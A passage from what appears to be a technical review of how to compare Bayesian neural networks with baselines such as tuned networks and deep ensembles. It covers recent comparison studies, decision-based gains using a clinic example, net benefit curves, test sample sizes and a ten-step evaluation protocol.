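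Recalibration is often not labelled as such. For example, choosing the width of a prior by log loss on validation data adjusts the model's confidence much as a temperature does, so a Bayesian network tuned this way has already been partly recalibrated. Equal access also means giving each method the same total number of labelled patients. If the clinic has 10,000, a method that needs no validation set should be free to train on all of them.

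An ensemble's temperature should be fitted after averaging its members' predictions. Averaging softens predictions, so well-calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble.

### Gains that shrank against stronger baselines

*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) examines a popular test in which small networks predict numbers such as the strength of concrete. Early experiments trained the networks for only 40 passes through the data, to compare the speed of different methods. Later papers compared new methods trained to convergence with baseline figures taken from the 40-pass experiments.

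Mukhoti and colleagues retrained one of those baselines, Monte Carlo dropout, for 4,000 passes on nine datasets. In a second experiment, they also searched for the best dropout rate and noise level on a validation set. The table gives the root mean squared error on four of the datasets. VMG, PBP-MV and the horseshoe network were newer Bayesian methods.

| Dataset | Dropout, 40 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes and search | VMG | PBP-MV | Horseshoe |
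|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 | 5.66 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| Protein structure | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 4.39 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.58 |

On the yacht data, VMG's error is 36% lower than the 40-pass baseline's but slightly higher than the tuned baseline's. On energy efficiency, longer training cut the baseline's error by a third, and the search halved what remained. Some gains survived, since PBP-MV still had the lowest error on four of the nine datasets.

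Dropout is an approximate Bayesian method, so this experiment can't show whether Bayesian methods beat ordinary networks. It shows how much of a reported gain can come from a baseline that has not finished training. The comparison may now be unfair to the rival methods, because Mukhoti and colleagues copied those methods' figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods with the same search.

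*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with a larger single network. According to *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, this study and a 2024 follow-up found that a single network large enough to match an ensemble's accuracy also matches the quality of its uncertainty estimates. On this account, ensembles give better uncertainty estimates because they are more accurate, not because their members are diverse.

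The finding weakens a common argument for both ensembles and Bayesian networks, which is that disagreement among networks provides information that a single network lacks. It doesn't establish whether a larger network needs more or less computation than an ensemble to reach the same accuracy. Anyone who reports a gain from averaging should therefore also show the result for a larger network using the same amount of computation.

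### Recent head-to-head comparisons

Four studies from 2025 compare methods directly. They score predictions, so they can rule out some explanations for a gain but can't show that anyone would make better decisions.

#### Sampling against variational inference

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025), a longer comparison of the two approaches, includes their curve-fitting experiments in which wide variational networks with sigmoid units ignored the data. It also varies network depth from one to six layers of 20 units. Variational networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, generally improved with depth. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not, and its running time grew more than 15-fold with ReLU units and more than 30-fold with sigmoid units.

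A fair comparison has to account for computation. For a one-layer ReLU network with 20 units, one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took as long as 35 variational runs, so a fair baseline for the sampler is an ensemble of up to 35 variational networks. Sheinkman and Wade combined ten, trained from different random starts, and found accuracy comparable to the sampler's for much less computation. Stacking, which chooses the networks' weights to give the best predictions on left-out data, did only slightly better than weighting them equally. They also combined ten runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which took far more computation, and found no considerable improvement over a single run.

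*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found the opposite ranking, with sampling giving the most reliable uncertainty estimates and variational inference depending more on the network's design. Changing only the type of unit left accuracy similar but altered calibration drastically. Either ranking therefore needs a new test before it is applied to a different network. Sheinkman and Wade compared only Bayesian methods, so their study can help someone choose an approximation but can't show whether to use one at all.

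#### Energies of atoms

Farris and colleagues compared variational networks with an ensemble of ordinary networks. The networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, much faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations that supply the training data. The main dataset has 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. The researchers used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and repeated the experiment with only 20% of the training and tuning data. All the networks had two layers of 15 units. The ensemble had five members and the variational networks averaged 20 samples, so the ensemble needed a quarter as many passes to predict an energy.

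The two variational methods use different approximate posteriors: in the Gaussian one the weights are independent, and in the radial one they all share a random scale. The table gives the average energy error, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the log loss, which can be negative and is better when lower. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Method | Error, all data | Log loss, all data | Error, 20% of data | Log loss, 20% of data |
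|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 35 | −3.3 |
| Gaussian variational | 21 | −2.9 | 54 | −0.5 |
| Radial variational | 21 | −2.2 | 77 | 58 |

With all the data, the ensemble's error was less than a third of the variational networks' error. Its lead was smaller with 20% of the data, where the Gaussian method had a lower root mean squared error than the ensemble (259 against 291), which suggests it made fewer extreme mistakes. Training on forces as well as energies caused part of the variational networks' error. When the Gaussian method trained on energies alone, its error was 14. For forces, the posterior was so wide that averaging the samples made predictions worse, so Farris and colleagues used one pass with the average weights instead.

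With little data, the radial network had the best calibration of the three methods (an error of 0.05, against 0.20 for the ensemble and 0.27 for the Gaussian method) but by far the worst log loss, so a study that reported only calibration would have ranked it first. A few extreme errors can produce this pattern. If 1% of predictions miss by 100 times their stated standard deviation, each adds about 5,000 to the total log loss, which raises the average by about 50, but together they change the share of values inside any interval by at most one percentage point.

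Farris and colleagues also tested 7,165 small organic molecules. The variational networks were competitive or better in calibration and energy accuracy, while the ensemble stayed ahead on most other measures. The lead on titanium dioxide therefore does not carry over fully to a more varied set of molecules.

#### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

If ensembles cover several regions of the weights and Bayesian approximations describe the surroundings of one region, combining them should work better than using either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this on photographs, film reviews and molecules in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 30 networks, used several approximations to turn each trained network into a Bayesian one, and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks.

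The approximations included last-layer Laplace and SWAG, which continues training with a constant step size and fits a Gaussian to the weights that the network passes through. SWA keeps only the average of those weights, so each member is still a single network. The table gives the log loss on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Networks in the ensemble | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
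|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

The Bayesian versions are better with one or two networks, but ordinary ensembles are better with five or more. On the other datasets, ordinary ensembles generally led from about ten networks on. Drawing more samples did not change this. Shrinking the spread of each Gaussian improved the log loss in all but one case, which suggests that the approximations added too much uncertainty to predictions that ensembling had already made less confident. Calibration followed the same pattern. SWAG's calibration error rose from 0.020 with one network to 0.079 with twenty, while the ordinary ensemble's fell from 0.066 to 0.049.

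SWAG's advantage in small ensembles also shrinks once we count computation. On this dataset, SWAG doubles the training of each network, so one SWAG network (0.960) should be compared with two ordinary ones (0.885), and it does worse. Jordahn and colleagues also tried 21 step sizes for each network, which took 21 times as much training as the network itself. A user could tune the step size once and reuse it, but would still need far more memory than for a plain ensemble of the same size, because SWAG stores up to 100 past versions of the weights.

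The Laplace approximation needs almost no extra training, so it is fairer to compare it with one ordinary network, which it beats (0.997 against 1.022). But Jordahn and colleagues chose its prior by log loss on validation data, a step they liken to a form of calibration. For the ordinary networks, they used those data only to decide when to stop training. Fitting a temperature to the single network might close the gap.

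Ensembles of Monte Carlo dropout networks kept a small lead over plain ensembles on the film reviews and molecules, even with 20 members (a log loss of 0.381 against 0.388 on the reviews). Jordahn and colleagues attribute this lead to better-tuned regularisation rather than to averaging. Ensembles of Bayesian networks also remained slightly better at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but large ensembles of them made worse predictions on the familiar inputs. A clinic would benefit from that trade only if scans from unfamiliar sources were common and it could send them to a specialist.

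## Measuring a gain in decision quality

Most comparisons of Bayesian neural networks with other methods still measure only the quality of the predictions. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), for example, reports accuracy, log loss, calibration error, the Brier score and how well the network detects unfamiliar inputs, none of which measures the loss from a decision.

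### The quantity to estimate

The gain from replacing model *A* with model *B* is the average reduction in loss on the same patients:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^{A}(x),y)-\ell(a^{B}(x),y)\big]$$

Here *a*<sup>A</sup>(*x*) is again the action under model *A*. The average is over the patients the clinic will see, so a test set gives only an estimate of Δ. If the Bayesian network's extra computation costs the clinic 0.004 units per patient, the gain falls by that amount.

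Suppose 1,000 patients fall into four groups:

| Patients | True risk | Single network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With the clinic's usual costs and a treatment threshold of 0.1, the two networks lead to different actions only for the 50 patients in the second row. Sending them home has an expected loss of 54 units, and treating them has an expected loss of 44. The difference is 10 units over 1,000 patients, so Δ is 0.010 units per patient.

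### Fixed costs or a range of thresholds

Researchers who choose the costs after seeing the results can pick costs that favour their method. In this example, the Bayesian network has no advantage at a threshold of 0.2, because both networks lead to the same treatments. At 0.35 it has a large advantage, because only the Bayesian network leads the clinic to treat the 150 patients in the third row. A clinic that knows its costs should therefore write them down before the test.

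Often the costs are uncertain. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the weight given to each error is subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, therefore proposed evaluating a model over a range of thresholds, using only the data set on which it is tested. For each threshold *t*, they compute the net benefit:

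$$\mathrm{NB}(t)=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*TP* is the number of ill patients treated and *FP* the number of healthy patients treated, out of *n* patients. At a threshold of 0.1 the last factor is 1/9, so treating nine healthy patients cancels out the benefit of treating one ill patient. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

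Net benefit is the clinic's loss on a different scale. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *C*<sub>FP</sub>/*C*<sub>FN</sub>, and the number of missed cases is the number of ill patients minus *TP*, so

$$\text{loss per patient}=C_{FN}\,\big(\text{share of patients who are ill}-\mathrm{NB}\big)$$

The difference in loss between two models is therefore *C*<sub>FN</sub> times the difference in net benefit. For the four groups, the curves pass through these points:

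| Threshold | Treat everyone | Single network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | −0.099 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.35 | −0.352 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 0.10, the Bayesian network's lead is 0.0011 before rounding, and multiplying it by 9 gives the gain of 0.010 again.

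Vickers and Elkin first applied the method to models that predict whether a prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict which men would have cancer on a biopsy. The areas under their ROC curves were 0.67 and 0.61, but the model with the higher area was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear from these measures whether doctors should use either. The decision curves resolved this by showing that neither model did better than giving a biopsy to every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would accept a risk that high before having a biopsy.

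A range of thresholds needs a justification, because a wide enough range will usually include some where the new model does better. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the risk at which it would be unreasonable not to act. The upper limit is rightly based on a judgement about harms. The lower limit is less convincing, because a threshold should depend on how bad it is to miss a bleed compared with acting unnecessarily, not on how common bleeding is.

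### A better distribution or a better rule?

A new model often comes with a new decision rule. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, note that a gain in utility can come from a better distribution, a better rule or both, and that a comparison has to separate these before crediting the model. The simplest way is to score each model under both rules. The default rule here is to treat when illness is more likely than not, and the cost-aware rule is to treat above 0.1. For the four groups, the losses per patient are:

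| | Default rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.739 | 0.289 |
| Bayesian network | 0.739 | 0.279 |

A study that compared the single network under the default rule with the Bayesian network under the cost-aware rule would report a gain of 0.460. Of this, 0.450 comes from changing the rule, which the clinic could have done without a Bayesian network. The remaining 0.010 comes from the better distribution and is the difference within the right-hand column. The difference in the left-hand column is zero because the default rule treats only the 50 patients at highest risk, whichever network the clinic uses.

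The cost-aware rule can also increase costs. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested "System One" models, which return probabilities for a list of answers supplied by the user instead of writing text. One task was to assign priorities to support tickets, where setting the priority too low cost up to 20 times as much as setting it too high. The paper compared each model's cost when taking its top answer with its cost when choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost. For Jev, the commercial model in the test, choosing by expected cost could cost more than taking the top answer.

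Jev was underconfident on every question in the main calibration test, which probably explains this result. A cost-aware rule gives weight to unlikely but high-loss outcomes, so it acts on them too often when a model overestimates their probability. Bayesian networks can have the same problem, since averaging over weights usually makes predictions less confident. If the Bayesian network gave the 750 low-risk patients a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.02, the cost-aware rule would treat all of them. The clinic's loss would then be 0.879 per patient, compared with 0.739 under the default rule.

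### Thresholds, validation data and shift

As in the temperature-scaling example, a clinic can correct for inaccurate probabilities by moving its threshold to the value that gives the lowest loss on validation data. In the example, a threshold of 0.04 would make the clinic treat the 50 patients to whom the single network gives a probability of 0.05, and still send home the 750 to whom it gives 0.02. Its loss would fall to 0.279, the same as with the Bayesian network. The table should therefore have a third column, in which each model uses its own tuned threshold.

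Choosing a threshold also takes a lot of data. In a validation set of 1,000 patients, about 6 of the 50 disputed patients are ill on average, and treating all 50 is worthwhile only if more than 5 are ill. In 27% of such validation sets, 4 or fewer are ill, and the clinic would wrongly choose the higher threshold. Researchers should set the thresholds before they look at any test outcomes, or the test will favor the model whose threshold happens to suit the test set best.

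The test patients should resemble those the clinic will see. If scans like those of the 50 disputed patients carry a risk of 0.08 at another hospital, treating such a patient raises the expected loss by 0.20 instead of lowering it by 0.20. The Bayesian network's expected loss would then be 0.010 per patient higher than the single network's, with the same weights and threshold. Testing on randomly held-out patients from the first hospital would not show this. Researchers who expect a new scanner, hospital or season can hold out all the data from one hospital, or the most recent months, and report the gain on that set separately. The RETINA benchmark did this with images from India, and the methods ranked differently there.

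### How many test cases?

In the example, the clinic's actions differ on 5% of patients, whose true risk is 0.12. For an ill patient in this group, switching to the Bayesian network saves 9 units. For a healthy one, it loses 1. For everyone else it changes nothing. The mean gain and the variance per patient are

$$\Delta=0.05\,(0.12\times 9-0.88\times 1)=0.01$$

$$\sigma^2=0.05\,(0.12\times 81+0.88\times 1)-0.01^2\approx 0.53$$

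The standard deviation is about 0.73, or 73 times the mean. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, a test needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 41{,}500$$

patients. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

This calculation assumes that both models make predictions for the same patients. If the clinic used each model on a separate group, the variation in losses between patients would no longer cancel out, and the clinic would need about 235,000 patients in each group.

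Only the patients for whom the two models lead to different actions affect Δ, about 2,070 of 41,500. The clinic has to run both models on everyone, but it needs to find out the true condition of only these 2,070. If that takes a biopsy or a year of follow-up, the effort is about a twentieth of what checking everyone would take. The test is then simply whether more than 10% of the 2,070, or 207 people, are ill, because above that rate treating them is the better decision. If their true risk is 12%, 248 will be ill on average.

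The number of test patients needed falls quickly as the disputed patients' true risk moves away from the threshold. If that risk were 0.20, the gain would be 0.05 per patient and about 2,700 test patients would be enough. A clinic can run both models on unlabelled patients and count the disagreements before deciding whether to do the test.

Vickers and colleagues report similar numbers for a model used to decide who needs a prostate biopsy. With 600 patients and a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.1674, against 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 men a biopsy without missing more cancers. They would need 20,000 patients to show a difference by checking whether the confidence interval around the model's net benefit curve excludes the curve for biopsying everyone. They would need only four or five times the original 600 if they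 calculated an interval for the difference between the curves, because a sample that happens to contain few cancers lowers both curves together. To compare two models whose difference is half as large, they estimate needing 10,000 to 12,000 patients at a threshold of 10%, 50,000 at 7.5% and many millions at 5%.

They conclude that clinics should not wait for a significant result. Someone choosing between two buses, with an estimated 70% chance of arriving on time on one and 67% on the other, should take the first, however uncertain the estimates. Likewise, a clinic that must treat patients tomorrow should use the model with the higher estimated net benefit. Collecting more data is worthwhile only if it might improve the choice enough to justify the effort.

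This is right for a clinic whose losses already include everything it cares about. In the example, a test on 10,000 patients would favour the better model about 92% of the time but give a significant result only 28% of the time, so insisting on significance would often leave the clinic with the worse model. A researcher who claims that Bayesian networks improve decisions, however, is generalising to other clinics and other data, and can wait for more evidence before making the claim. If the interval includes zero, the question of whether the claim is true is still open.

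A paired bootstrap gives such an interval. It draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, then computes the difference between the two models on that set. Sharma and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the test set includes several scans from the same patient, the bootstrap should draw whole patients, since those scans are not independent. Song and colleagues similarly draw questions from the same source as a group.

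### Training again on different data

A large test set lets us compare two trained networks precisely, but it helps little in comparing the methods used to train them, because training again on another sample of patients could give a different result. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters when data are scarce.

They compared six methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones (the energy efficiency of buildings, the strength of concrete, the movement of a robot arm and the resistance of yachts). All the methods used the same small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each and tested it on a fixed test set. The smaller datasets had too few examples for the largest training sizes.

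Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for numerical forecasts; lower is better. It averages over yes-or-no decisions at every possible cut-off, as Schneider and colleagues note, so it does not give any particular user's loss. The table shows the average score on the artificial data and the standard deviation over the 50 training sets of 50 examples.

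| Method | 30 examples | 50 | SD at 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.310 | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.247 | 0.216 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| Variational inference | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.016 | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| SWAG | 1.399 | 1.287 | 2.553 | 0.424 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
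| Conformal prediction | 0.314 | 0.240 | 0.021 | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.185 |

The ensemble was best with 30 training examples, and dropout was best with 50 or more. With 50 examples, dropout led the ensemble by 0.014 (0.192 against 0.206). Each method's score varies by about 0.015 to 0.017 from one training set to another, so the difference between two new scores varies by about 0.023. A new run would show the better method ahead 80% of the time only if the true gap were at least 0.84 × 0.023, or about 0.019. Using a fuller statistical model, Zhan and colleagues put this minimum gap at 0.021 and estimate that a new run with 50 examples would show dropout ahead only 72% of the time. They conclude that reaching 80% takes at least 200 training examples.

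Averaging over 50 training sets shrinks the random error by a factor of about seven, which makes it almost certain that dropout is better on average at this size. A typical paper trains each method only once, so its comparison has the larger random error of a single run.

The ranking also depended on the dataset. The next table gives the probability that dropout has a better average score than the ensemble.

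| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy efficiency dataset, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the concrete dataset, even 200 examples were not enough to show which method was better. No single training size was large enough to make the rankings reliable on every dataset.

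Some baselines were poorly calibrated. The single network's predicted variance collapsed during training, so its 90% intervals contained almost none of the true values on the artificial data. With 50 examples, the ensemble's intervals contained 58% of the true values, dropout's 69% and the conformal method's 93%. Recalibrating the single network, the ensemble and dropout on held-out data might have changed their order. SWAG also failed to train in 42% of the runs with 30 artificial examples and 12% of those with 50. The table leaves out these runs, although a user would have to deal with such failures. The study covers only small regression networks, and a clinic's losses could vary more or less than these scores.

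If *R* pairs of retrained networks predict for the same *n* test patients, the variance of the estimated gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ<sub>train</sub> is how much the gain varies between training runs. More test patients reduce only the second term. Suppose the gain is 0.010 on average and σ<sub>train</sub> is 0.020. One pair of networks, tested on any number of patients, would then show the right sign 69% of the time, and a significance test with 80% power would need about 31 pairs. For large networks that is out of reach, so a claim that rests on one training run applies to the trained networks and not to the methods.

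### Benchmarks that score decisions

According to Fortuin and colleagues, a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar recommended deriving scores from the utilities of decisions in real applications, rather than from likelihood alone. The group also thought that the field relied too heavily on image benchmarks, and suggested fine-tuning language models on small datasets, active learning, and artificial problems in which one decision affects the next.

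Some benchmarks, such as URSABench and the Neural Testbed, already include decisions. Schneider and colleagues, whose utility-weighted metrics are one answer to the group's request, consider these benchmarks' decision problems too artificial to be much of a guide to real ones. Their own wind-power study avoids this by using market prices.

The seminar also recommended benchmarks that are hard for ordinary deep learning but that Bayesian methods can handle. These benchmarks help identify where Bayesian methods are worth the effort, but not how often they are, because the designers choose problems that favor those methods. A clinic would learn more from a benchmark whose tasks were chosen before anyone knew which method would do best.

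### When people make the final choice

So far the clinic has followed a rule, but in most hospitals a doctor reads the forecast and decides. The action in the formula for Δ is then the doctor's, and a better model may change it less than it would change the rule's action, or not at all.

Suppose doctors follow the forecast for 60% of the disputed patients, regardless of who is ill, and otherwise do what they would have done with the old model. The gain falls from 0.010 to 0.006 per patient, and the test needs about 69,000 patients instead of 41,500. If the doctors have information that the network lacks, and override it mostly when it is wrong, the gain could exceed 0.010. Only a test with doctors can distinguish these cases.

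Vickers and colleagues note that studies of a model's effect on patients in practice are sometimes warranted. In such a study each patient gets one treatment, chosen with the help of one model, so the comparison is no longer paired and needs far more patients. It is easier to show doctors past cases with known outcomes. Different doctors see the same case with forecasts from different models, which keeps the comparison within cases. Since the differences in action come mainly from cases where the models disagree, the researchers can show more of those and weight the results to correct for it. Doctors may behave differently when no patient is waiting, so the result only estimates what they would do in practice.

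The study must also show both models' forecasts in the same format. If the Bayesian network's forecast is a range and the single network's is one number, the study can't separate the network's effect on the doctors' decisions from the range's effect. A two-by-two design again solves this by showing each model's forecast in each format. The single network's range can come from a small ensemble or a conformal method.

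### A protocol

1. List the possible actions and outcomes, and assign a loss to each combination. Include the cost of computation and of referring patients. If the losses are uncertain, state a range of thresholds and the reason for it.
2. Choose the baselines, including at least a tuned single network, the same network recalibrated and a deep ensemble. Give every method the same labelled data and tuning effort.
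3. Set aside a test set from the place and period in which people will use the model. If they may use it elsewhere, set aside a second test set that reflects the change.
4. Choose all settings, temperatures and thresholds on validation data, and then fix them.
5. Run the models on the test inputs before looking at the outcomes. Count the cases in which the actions differ, and calculate how many of these the test needs. If there are too few, collect more cases or accept that the test will probably be inconclusive.
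6. Establish the true outcome for the cases in which the actions differ. A random sample of the others is enough to estimate each model's total loss.
7. Score every model under the default rule, the cost-aware rule and its own tuned threshold. Base the comparison of models on differences within a column.
8. Repeat the training with new random starts and, if possible, new samples of training data. Report how much the gain varies, and count failed runs as failures.
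9. Report the average gain with an interval from a paired bootstrap, the number of cases in which each model's action was better, and the decision curves over the stated range.
10. If people will make the final choice, repeat the comparison with their decisions in place of the rule's.
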